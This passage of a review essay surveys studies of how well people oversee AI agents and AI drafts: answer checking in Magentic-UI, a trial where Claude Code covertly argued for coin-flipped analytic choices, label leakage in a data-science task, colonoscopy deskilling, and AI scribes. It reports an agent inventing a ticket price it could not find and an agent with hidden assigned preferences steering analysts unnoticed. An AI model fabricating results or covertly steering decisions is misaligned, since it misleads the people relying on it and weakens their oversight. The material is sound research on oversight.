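*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people checking an agent's answers rather than its code. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. The agent, Magentic-UI, looks things up on websites and keeps a trace, a record of its steps with screenshots.

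In the first, participants ran three tasks at once and could step in whenever they liked. The errors were the agent's own, not planted. The final result was wrong in 1 of 9 attempts to order a pizza, 5 of 10 attempts to list a website's tuna appetisers, and 10 of 12 attempts to work out whether an annual aquarium pass would save money. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the youth ticket price and made one up. Three participants noticed, but none got the right answer. Another said "I'm just gonna trust it" after seeing that the agent was not using the official website.

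The second study compared three ways of summarising the trace. Participants judged finished answers, two wrong and one right for each display. They identified the wrong answers as wrong 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a written summary linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between displays, so easier questions may explain some of the gap. But participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart makes this mistake easy, because an agent can follow a sensible series of steps and still misread a price in one of them.

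For the third study, the researchers built the checklist into the full trace and tested it on 12 new people. Each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong, using the new display for four and the original trace for the other four. Accuracy was 77.1% with the new display and 72.9% with the original trace, a difference of two judgements out of 48.

The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers, or 54%, with each display, so that small gain did not come from catching more errors. The two extra correct judgements were on right answers, two of which participants had rejected with the old display.

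Participants did find errors faster, in 230 seconds instead of 271, although this difference could be due to chance. Their confidence in the wrong answers they accepted rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale, which was only just statistically significant. With the new display, they were more confident when they accepted a wrong answer than when they correctly rejected one (4.2).

The checklist may have misled participants. The researchers prepared it by hand from the trace, and if a requirement was wrongly listed as complete in the trace, they marked it with a green tick. Participants could also browse the web freely, and many redid the task themselves. Several said they would not do this in everyday life, so they might catch fewer errors outside the laboratory.

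### Actions, code and answers compared

The three main experiments tested different jobs:

| | Approving actions | Checking code | Checking answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment | Anthropic | Dissanayake and colleagues | Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, third study |
| Participants | 1,053 | 36 | 12 |
| How common hidden errors were | One prompt per session | One task in three | One answer in two |
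| Catch rate | 13.6% | 39% | 54% |
| False alarm rate | Not reported | Not reported | 4% |
| Confidence when they missed an error | Not reported | About 4 out of 5 | 3.6 to 4.8 out of 7 |

The catch rates do not show that approving actions is harder than checking code or answers, because the experiments with higher catch rates also had more frequent errors and gave participants minutes rather than seconds to think. The tasks also required different things. Anthropic's testers could have caught the dangerous command by reading a line of text, so they probably missed it because they weren't paying attention. Participants who checked code often paid attention but did not know which test to run. Those who checked answers had to notice what was missing, such as a price the agent never found.

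Supervision can still protect people. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) examined web pages designed to manipulate visitors, for example by tricking them into agreeing to something. In 14 of 16 tasks, participants were less likely to be tricked when they supervised an agent. They often avoided the trick by stopping the task as soon as the agent did something unexpected, which would also stop some harmless work. They also focused on the agent's path and paid less attention to the rest of the page.

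The gap between confidence and detection also appears in other experiments. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) asked 86 Python programmers to judge AI-written assertions, which are statements in code about what should be true when the code runs. The programmers judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately but 49% of the incorrect ones, and they were about equally confident in both cases. Plain-language explanations gave no overall benefit. Wu and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code but were more likely to believe it was secure.

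Reviewers who notice an error may still let it through. In *EduPanel* (2026), an experiment outside software, experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. They disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. But they changed their own ratings in only 21% of cases with a planted error, barely more than the 17% with a correct rating.

### Decline within an hour and over months

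Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, but this does not show that people get worse at catching them over months. Someone who is tired after 50 prompts may be alert again the next morning. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, software practitioners described becoming less careful over time and clicking through familiar prompts, sometimes because they were in a hurry. The decline they described could equally have happened within an afternoon or over a year.

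A decline within each session can also look like a decline over months if sessions get longer. Suppose a developer always catches 17% of dangerous commands among her first 50 prompts of the day and 5% after that. If the share of prompts that come after the fiftieth grows from 20% in January to 60% in June, her average catch rate falls from 14.6% to 9.8%. She is still as attentive at any given point in the day, and shorter sessions would raise her average again.

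Oversight erosion would instead lower her catch rate at the same point in the day, for errors of the same difficulty. These experiments could not detect this because none followed people beyond a single session. The closest evidence comes from Dissanayake and colleagues, who found that frequent users of agents caught about as many defects as other people. This is slight evidence against a large decline, but frequent users may have been more careful to begin with.

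In interviews before the experiment, one person said they checked an AI's work at first and then stopped: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." That could be complacency or a sensible response to a good record, depending on how often the AI was wrong.

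## Experiments on decisions with no single right answer

Planted errors can test reviewers only on questions with a known right answer, but many choices in expert work have several defensible answers. The invoice page at the online shop could offer customers all their invoices, which is convenient, or only those from the last two years, which exposes less if someone breaks into an account. If the agent picks one option and the developer approves it without considering the other, no test fails and an auditor finds no defect. Her managers may still assume that she weighed convenience against privacy, although nobody did.

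People who delegate work to AI agents often expect to keep decisions with no single right answer for themselves. Anthropic (2025) interviewed 53 of its own engineers and researchers, who consistently said they did not use Claude for strategic thinking or for design decisions that need "taste", although many expected that boundary to move as models improved. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes this division of work as the usual assumption about delegation, with the agent doing the calculations and the expert deciding what to measure and how to interpret ambiguous evidence.

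### A coin flip for each decision

Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested that assumption in a randomised trial for Anthropic, reported in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (2026). They asked 50 practitioners of causal inference, the statistics of cause and effect, to analyse a dataset with Claude Code. Each played the lead analyst for a fictional farming cooperative that subsidises a voluntary advisory service, and had to recommend either extending the service to all farms or ending it. The cooperative's board wanted the service to raise productivity by at least 3–4%, according to a Chinese news report on the trial, IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026).

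The analysts had to make four analytical decisions before the recommendation:

| Decision | One defensible option | The other |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| Comparison method | Adjusting for differences between farms | Difference-in-differences |
| Farms covered | All members | Enrolled farms only |
| Weighting | By each farm's production | Every farm equally |
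| Recommendation | Roll out | Discontinue |

For each analyst and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the trial, explains that the agent had hidden instructions to argue for that option honestly, without falsifying data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. No analyst suspected that anyone had assigned the agent's views.

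The coin flips make it possible to measure deference without knowing the right answer. Earlier research on overreliance needed a right answer because it counted how often people accepted wrong advice. Suppose an agent always recommends yield per hectare and 86% of analysts use it. They may have deferred to the agent, or 86% of them may have preferred that measure anyway. When a coin flip sets the agent's preference, the analysts whose agent favours yield per hectare are similar on average to those whose agent favours the alternative, so any systematic difference between their choices comes from the agent.

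### From an 86% match to a 72-point effect

Across the four analytical decisions, analysts chose the option their agent favoured 86% of the time. An analyst who ignored the agent would have matched it about half the time.

If the two options are equally popular, 86% of analysts choose yield per hectare when the agent favours it and 14% choose it when the agent favours the alternative. The agent's preference raises the share by 72 percentage points, the effect Herdağdelen and colleagues report. The result is the same when one option is more popular. Suppose 98% choose yield per hectare when the agent favours it and 26% choose it when the agent favours the alternative. Then 98% of the first group and 74% of the second match their agent, which averages 86%, and the difference between 98% and 26% is again 72 points. In general, the effect in percentage points is twice the average percentage of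 analysts who match their agent, minus 100.

The coin flip determined the analyst's choice in about 72% of decisions. In the other 28%, the analyst would have chosen the same option whichever one the agent favoured. The agent favoured that option half the time by chance, which adds 14 percentage points and brings total agreement to about 86%. This interpretation assumes that nobody chose an option because the agent opposed it.

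In 77% of decisions, the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a side. Analysts who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed with them, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed.

The coin for the final recommendation had much less effect. Analysts were about 17 percentage points more likely to recommend a policy if the agent favoured it, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). This may be because an analyst who has just estimated a gain of 6% would find it awkward to recommend ending the service, whatever the agent prefers. The agent's preference also seemed to make analysts 23 percentage points more likely to recommend a policy that conflicted with their own estimate, but this could also be due to chance (p = 0.110).

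By then, the earlier decisions had shaped the estimate. Suppose the service raises yield per hectare by 5% but yield per unit of operating cost by only 2%. The choice of measure then determines whether the service passes the board's threshold. In an exploratory analysis, the four earlier coin flips alone predicted 82% of the recommendations to roll out or discontinue, while always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. With about 50 recommendations, the 95% interval around 82% runs from roughly 69% to 90%. A manager who reviewed only the recommendation would examine the decision over which the agent had the least direct influence and miss the earlier decisions that largely produced it.

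### Persuaded, or going along

Following the agent was not necessarily a failure, because both options were defensible and a good argument for one was a reason to choose it. Herdağdelen and colleagues do not establish whether their analysts were persuaded or merely went along.

KIberblick notes that the agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option. Even if every analyst was persuaded, a coin flip had decided which argument each of them heard. A follow-up trial could also randomise whether the agent gives reasons. If analysts were influenced as much by a preference stated without reasons as by one with reasons, persuasion would explain little of the effect. Another group could hear the best case for both options, which would show how many analysts had views of their own.

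When the researchers asked analysts to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and 15% mentioned the agent. The title of KIberblick's article translates as "Experts follow the agent without noticing", which is a stronger claim than this evidence supports. People usually justify a choice with reasons and don't say where they heard them, so an analyst could leave out the agent while knowing what it had contributed. The analysts recalled most of their decisions accurately. But someone who read only their justifications would seldom learn that an agent had been involved. Just over half (52%) rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's, and those who had followed the agent every time were as confident in the recommendation as the other analysts.

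The trial may not show how much analysts would defer at work. The participants were paid and their client was fictional, so no real farm would lose its adviser if they chose carelessly. They knew the statistical methods but not farming, so few probably had firm opinions about how to measure a farm's productivity. Someone who had worked for the cooperative for years might defer less. Nearly a third of the participants had at most two years' experience in analysis. IT之家 reports that experience, education and trust in AI did not reliably change the effect, but with 50 people the trial could have missed a moderate difference.

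The researchers registered their analysis plan after the first 17 participants had started, which gives less protection against choosing analyses to suit the results. The 72-point effect is too large to depend on such choices, but the smaller effects warrant more caution.

Each session took about an hour, so the trial cannot show whether deference grows over months of delegation. A company could test this by randomising which option its agents prefer in decisions where it would accept either, if its staff agreed in advance. If analysts matched the agent 70% of the time in January and 80% in June, the effect of the agent's preference on how often they chose an option would have risen from 40 to 60 percentage points. Detecting that rise would take about 290 decisions in each period.

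### Fewer errors and less independence

The agent seems to have improved the analyses in other respects. IT之家 reports that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it, and that the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. If the two groups were equally skilled, measuring only errors and time would have shown a clear success.

The loss of independence becomes a problem when many people use the same model. In the trial, coin flips gave different analysts different advice, but agents in ordinary use consistently favour particular options. Without instructions to favour anything, the agent chose the same five options in 91% of runs. Suppose 20 teams analyse the same programme and would otherwise split evenly between two measures of productivity. If they all use an agent that favours the same measure, and defer to it as much as the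 analysts in the trial did, about 17 teams will choose that measure. Independent teams would agree that strongly only about once in 400 times, so a reader might take the agreement as strong evidence that the measure is right. This calculation may overstate the problem, because an agent without instructions to take a side might give less one-sided advice.

A confident colleague who spoke first might sway people just as much, and the trial had no group that received advice from a human. But different teams would get their advice from different colleagues.

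### When the person cannot judge the method

All the analysts in the coin-flip trial knew the statistical methods. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) studied people with a wider range of expertise. They asked 20 employees of a large technology company to think aloud while working with GitHub Copilot's agent. Five were data scientists, and the others were designers, product managers and software engineers.

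The task, taken from a real hiring test for data scientists, was to build a model that predicts which employees will leave. Participants had 30 minutes for it, while job applicants had several days. Participants read in the instructions that the data did not record who had left, so they had to invent a substitute measure. More than one was defensible, but the agent tended to introduce label leakage. For example, the agent might define anyone with fewer than five meetings a week as likely to leave, then give the model each person's number of meetings. The model will be almost perfectly accurate because it has recovered the definition, but no one will learn anything from it about who actually leaves.

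Fifteen participants produced a trained model. Eleven of the models had this leakage error, and none of those 11 participants noticed it. They were seven of the nine novices and four of the six experts, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Two participants who finished the whole task had asked agents to check the work and still missed the leakage.

Ma and colleagues rated how much of the decision-making each participant kept. Participants who kept more finished less of the task (a rank correlation of −0.59) but could explain the result better (+0.73). One designer sent the agent two prompts and handed in a complete analysis, but could not answer any of the researchers' questions about how it worked. A data scientist who began by exploring the data answered all of the questions but completed an eighth of the task. He had half an hour, and with several days he might have finished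 the task and still been able to explain the result.

The researchers also conclude that people who delegated more were more likely to produce invalid work, but the evidence for this is weaker. The nine participants who began by pasting the instructions into the agent averaged 51% on validity, compared with 65% for the five who began by exploring the data. But those who explored finished much less, and the graders left out questions that did not apply, so participants could not lose points for faults in a model they had not built.

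Experts more often slowed down to check the agent's work. All four participants who challenged its methods during review were experts, by their own ratings of their experience and skill. However, three of the eight experts scored zero on understanding, and the experts with low scores had delegated heavily. One heavy delegator said, "I don't verify thousands of lines of code." Reading the output without expertise did not help much. A designer who kept reading it said she could not "really pick out issues", and her validity score was 38%.

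Ma and colleagues studied 20 people from one company, so they present these results as hypotheses for larger studies. The coin-flip trial suggests another limit to expertise. Knowing the methods can help someone reject an invalid analysis, but it may not keep them from following the agent when both options are valid.

### What a signature is evidence of

An organisation that asks an expert to sign a report usually wants to know that the work is sound and that the expert made the important choices. Delegation can affect the two differently. In the coin-flip trial, the agent probably reduced the number of serious errors in the analyses, but a signature would have been poor evidence that the analyst had chosen the measure or the method. In the study by Ma and colleagues, a signature would have been poor evidence of sound work too, since most of the finished models had an error their authors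 had not noticed.

A second person's approval is a weaker check if both people use the same agent. Two independent analysts who each have an even chance of choosing either option will agree half the time. If each follows the same agent's preference 86% of the time, they will agree on about 76% of decisions, even though neither has seen the other's work.

People's own reports are also not enough to establish how involved they were. In the study by Ma and colleagues, seven of the 12 novices had described themselves as more involved than the researchers then observed, and none as less involved. Some of this gap may exist because the novices were describing their usual work, while the researchers observed them on an unfamiliar task.

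Asking the signer to explain the work is a better test of understanding. Only one of ten novices could say which features their model used, compared with four of seven experts. But analysts in the coin-flip trial could have passed this test by repeating their agent's reasons. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, sets himself a harder standard. Before putting his name to an analysis, he wants to be able to explain how its conclusions might change under the alternatives. Many analysts in the trial might have struggled with that, because in 39% of decisions they had neither taken a side nor asked what the alternatives were.

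## Evidence from medicine and office work

Doctors, like the analysts in the coin-flip trial, sign work that an AI has helped to prepare. Hospitals keep detailed records, so medicine has some of the best evidence outside software on how checking changes over months. However, most of the medical systems studied for that long are not agents. Some only advise, such as polyp detectors that mark suspicious spots on a screen while the doctor does the examination, and others write drafts, such as AI scribes that listen to a consultation and write the note.

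Doctors who use AI scribes or polyp detectors stay closer to the work than people who delegate to an agent. A doctor can check a draft note against her memory of what the patient said half an hour earlier. A developer who did not watch an agent write its code has no such memory, but she can test the code by running it, which a doctor cannot do with a note. Findings about these medical tools therefore apply to agents only by analogy.

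### Loss of skill and loss of effort

A reviewer may miss an error because she has lost the skill to detect it unaided, or because she still has the skill but doesn't look carefully enough. Either problem can lower the catch rate by the same amount. In Lijo's example, where finding a defect takes 5 minutes on average, a 12-minute check catches 91% of defects. If the reviewer's skill fades until finding a defect takes 10 minutes on average, the same check catches 70%. She would also catch 70% if she kept her skill but checked for only 6 minutes.

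An experimenter could separate the two by asking her to check for the full 12 minutes without AI. If she caught 91% again, she had only been making less effort. Taking away the AI without controlling her time and attention would not be enough, because someone used to searching less carefully may keep doing so.

Mitchell and colleagues also raise the possibility that people who use agents for a task while still learning it may never develop the skill. A study that compares people only with their own earlier performance could miss this, because a learner might improve and still end up less skilled than she would have been without AI.

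### Detecting growths in the bowel with and without AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Four Polish centres introduced an AI polyp detector in late 2021 and then used it only on some days. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced the detector with those done without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

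Before the introduction, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. Afterwards, they did so in 22.4% of 648, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5).

This detection rate depends on both how many patients have adenomas and how many of those cases the doctors catch. If 40% of patients had adenomas in both periods, the doctors' catch rate fell from 71% to 56%. But the detection rate would have fallen just as much if the catch rate had stayed at 71% and only 32% of the later patients had adenomas.

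The mix of patients may well have changed between the two periods. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on January 1, 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to take more people from their waiting lists. The number of diagnostic colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they did not know why doctors had referred 37% of the patients.

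Detection on the days with AI was also lower than before, at 25.3%, though this difference could be due to chance. Perhaps the AI only partly made up for less careful searching, or perhaps adenomas were rarer among the later patients. A comparison group could have helped distinguish these explanations, but all four centres in the study started using AI within three weeks of one another.

Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who rely on AI become less motivated and less focused when they work without it. That would be a loss of effort, although the paper's title refers to deskilling. The study measured unaided detection in everyday work, which would fall in either case, so the result can't distinguish lost effort from lost skill. Data on how long each doctor spent inspecting the bowel would have helped, but the researchers had none.

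If the decline was real, it also affects the many trials of the AI in which the same doctors examine patients with and without it. If using AI makes doctors worse at unaided examinations, the comparison group's results fall and the AI looks more useful than it is. The same problem arises when one reviewer checks code from both people who use agents and people who don't.

### Replies to the Polish study and a Norwegian trial

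Some researchers who replied to the study questioned whether such a decline would be harmful. In a letter with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) distinguish accepting a wrong suggestion from what they call skill reallocation. For example, a doctor whose AI reliably spots growths may practise spotting them less and concentrate on exposing the whole lining of the bowel. They consider this unsafe only if institutions fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or misleading. They say the Polish study shows reallocation already happening, but the study did not measure what else the doctors were attending to. In their published reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori call their work "hypothesis-generating" and ask for trials to test whether the effect is real.

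Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, report a trial at three Norwegian clinics in which 13 doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, so the Norwegian percentages are not directly comparable with the Polish ones:

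| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after its introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group detected significantly less after losing the AI than before getting it. The less experienced doctors' average detection rate rose, but nearly all of the increase disappears once the analysis accounts for which doctor did each colonoscopy, because the three who had detected the least at the start did few colonoscopies in the last phase. The less experienced doctors also had many months of extra practice, and without a comparison group of similar doctors who never used AI, it is hard to know whether they learned as much as they otherwise would have.

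The two studies' results can be reconciled. For experienced doctors, the 95% interval for the change in the odds of detection runs from a 24% fall to a 12% rise in the Norwegian study, and from a 47% fall to an 11% fall in the Polish one. A fall of between 11% and 24% would fit both. The experienced Norwegian doctors also detected no more with AI than without it, so they may have paid it little attention and not come to rely on it much.

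Pedersen and colleagues offer timing as another explanation. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped, and any decline may disappear once doctors stop using AI. A quick recovery would suggest a habit of searching less carefully rather than a lasting loss of skill, although skill can also return with practice. They also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline after AI was introduced.

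The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians in only one study, the Polish one. A single study is weak evidence for the general claim that AI makes doctors worse at their jobs.

### Doctors who keep more of the AI's notes

Data from AI scribes show how people treat drafts over a longer period. *AI Adoption and Productivity in Healthcare* (Aslim, Hoffmann and Yin, 2026) studied the staggered rollout of the scribe Abridge to 1,868 physicians at an American health network between May 2024 and November 2025. As physicians gained experience, they kept a larger share of the AI's notes. The share was about 5 percentage points higher in months 2 to 5 than in their first month, and about 12 points higher in months 6 to 12.

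On average, physicians kept only 29% of the notes. When they kept one, they left about 83% of its text unchanged, and this share also rose with experience. Aslim and colleagues call the pattern "deepening reliance" and see no shift towards more critical editing. Physicians spent less time writing notes after they received the scribe, and less still after the first three months. The researchers interpret this as growing efficiency, but writing time would also fall if physicians reviewed the drafts less carefully.

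The staggered rollout is less useful for studying editing than for measuring output. Physicians still waiting for the scribe have no AI drafts to edit, so they can't serve as a comparison group for changes in editing. Because physicians started on different dates, researchers can still compare new and experienced users in the same month, when both have the same version of the software. Even then, experienced users may need fewer edits because they have learned to speak in a way that produces better notes.

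Better drafts can increase acceptance. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that staff at a New York health system increased their use of AI-drafted replies to patients from 12% to 20% of drafts as the organisation refined the AI's instructions.

*Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236,153 Notes Generated* (Sanmark, Vartiainen and colleagues, 2026) found that clinicians in Sweden edited AI-generated notes about as much after their first two months of use as during them. The study covered 1,295 clinicians, some of whom had used the scribe, made by Tandem Health, for many months. The median editing time was 84.0 seconds in each user's first two months and 84.5 seconds afterwards, while the share of notes with no edits went from 42.4% to 41.2%. Some of the researchers are affiliated with Tandem Health, but the person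 who analysed the data is not.

The Swedish scribe requires a review period before a clinician can transfer a note to the medical record, and managers can monitor how often their staff edit. These features may have kept editing stable, or the American and Swedish results may differ because the studies measured different things. Sanmark and colleagues timed the interval from the first edit to the last, so a clinician who read a note closely and changed nothing would count as spending no time on it. They also could not tell whether clinicians had accepted the unedited notes, corrected them later in the medical record or discarded them.

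Changes in who uses an AI scribe can distort the average, as with Claude Code's users, because physicians' editing habits differ widely. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, the average share of words that a physician changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%.

*Implementation outcomes of AI documentation support in routine clinical practice* compared revisions among physicians with and without AI. The average number of revisions fell from 1.36 to 1.26 among AI users and from 1.27 to 1.23 among the others, a difference-in-differences of −0.06 that was not statistically significant. The researchers treated fewer revisions as a benefit, but they might also be a sign of weaker oversight.

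None of these studies measured how many errors the clinicians caught, so they cannot show that clinicians lost skill or reduced their effort without justification. No study seems to have tracked over months what share of errors clinicians catch in AI-drafted notes or messages.

### Edits that leave the error in place

Biro and colleagues (2025) planted errors in an experiment, but only in one simulated exercise. According to PCMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages, and four of the drafts contained errors. Medical Economics reports that all but one physician sent at least one reply containing an error.

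According to a summary by epocrates, between 13 and 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal adequately with the errors, which implies a catch rate of 25% to 35%. Yet they sent only 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited. Therefore, in at least a fifth of cases, a physician edited the draft but left the error in. Someone counting edits would have recorded these as active reviews.

The experiment does not show whether the physicians missed the errors because they lacked the knowledge to recognise them or because they read too quickly. Showing them the faulty sentences afterwards and asking whether anything was wrong would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

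The medical system closest to an agent is g-AMIE, a diagnostic AI that conducts the consultation and then sends its notes and a draft message for the patient to a physician. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) tested it in simulated consultations. Physicians accepted the message, with or without edits, in 93.3% of cases. They often edited the notes, especially the treatment plan, but their edits did not significantly improve the diagnoses or the plans when an independent panel compared the edited and unedited versions.

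The AI's work may already have been good enough to leave little to improve. The physicians may also have made unimportant changes or missed important problems. As in the experiment by Biro and colleagues, the number of edits is a poor measure of how much the review achieved. Neither study can show erosion, because neither followed physicians over time.

### What office workers say about supervising AI

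Evidence from other office work consists mostly of surveys. In December 2025 and January 2026, Hinds, Hoffman and colleagues (2026) surveyed 6,000 full-time workers who do most of their work on a computer for *The Work AI Index 2026*. Of these, 3,000 were in the United States and 1,500 each in Britain and Australia. Several of the researchers work at universities, but the report comes from the Work AI Institute, which belongs to Glean, a company that sells AI assistants and agents to businesses.

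In Glean's *Workers Say AI Saves 11 Hours a Week* (2026), workers reported spending 6.4 hours a week on "botsitting", which the report defines as giving the AI context, supervising its outputs, debugging errors, cleaning up its work and switching between tools. This is 37% of the roughly 17 hours a week they spend with AI. Because the definition covers more than checking, someone who spends five hours explaining tasks to a chatbot and never checks the answers would still count as a heavy botsitter.

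The survey also found that 69% of AI users admit to at least one kind of "botshitting", which means delivering AI-generated work that they "have not verified, do not fully understand, or cannot confidently stand behind". This category is broad too, covering both the 41% who sometimes deliver work they could not explain and the 28% who have blamed AI for their own mistakes. Blaming AI is weak evidence of how much someone checks. The 69% is the share of users who have ever done any of these things, not the share of outputs that went unchecked.

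Glean argues that much of the problem comes from AI tools that lack access to company information. Among workers with such tools, 54% deliver AI work they cannot explain, compared with 26% of other workers. Glean's products are meant to supply that information, so it has an interest in this explanation. Workers whose tools lack this access may also have more complicated jobs, which could account for some of the difference.

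The survey relies on people's own estimates of their behaviour, and reviewers often don't know what they missed. It covers AI tools in general, so its results can't be separated out for agents. It was also the first in its series and asked each person only once, so it cannot show whether anyone checks less than before. No study seems to have tracked how much the same office workers check over months, let alone the share of errors they catch.

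### More hours of checking, but a smaller share checked

People can spend more time supervising AI and still leave more work unchecked if AI increases output fast enough. Suppose an office worker receives 20 AI-written reports a week and checks each for 12 minutes, which takes 4 hours. A year later she receives 60 reports a week and spends 6.4 hours checking, which is enough for 32 of them at the same pace. Her checking time has risen by 60%, but the share of reports she checks has fallen from 100% to 53%.

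She could truthfully say in a survey that she checks more than ever and that she sends out work she hasn't verified. Similarly, at the company with the doubling target, people wrote more reviews, but those reviews covered a smaller share of changes.

The extra hours do not necessarily keep errors from getting through. If one report in ten has a serious error and finding it takes 5 minutes on average, about 0.2 errors a week escaped at first, and about 3.1 escape now that 28 reports go unchecked. If she divided the same 6.4 hours equally among all 60 reports, about 1.7 would escape, because she finds the most errors in the first few minutes of a check.
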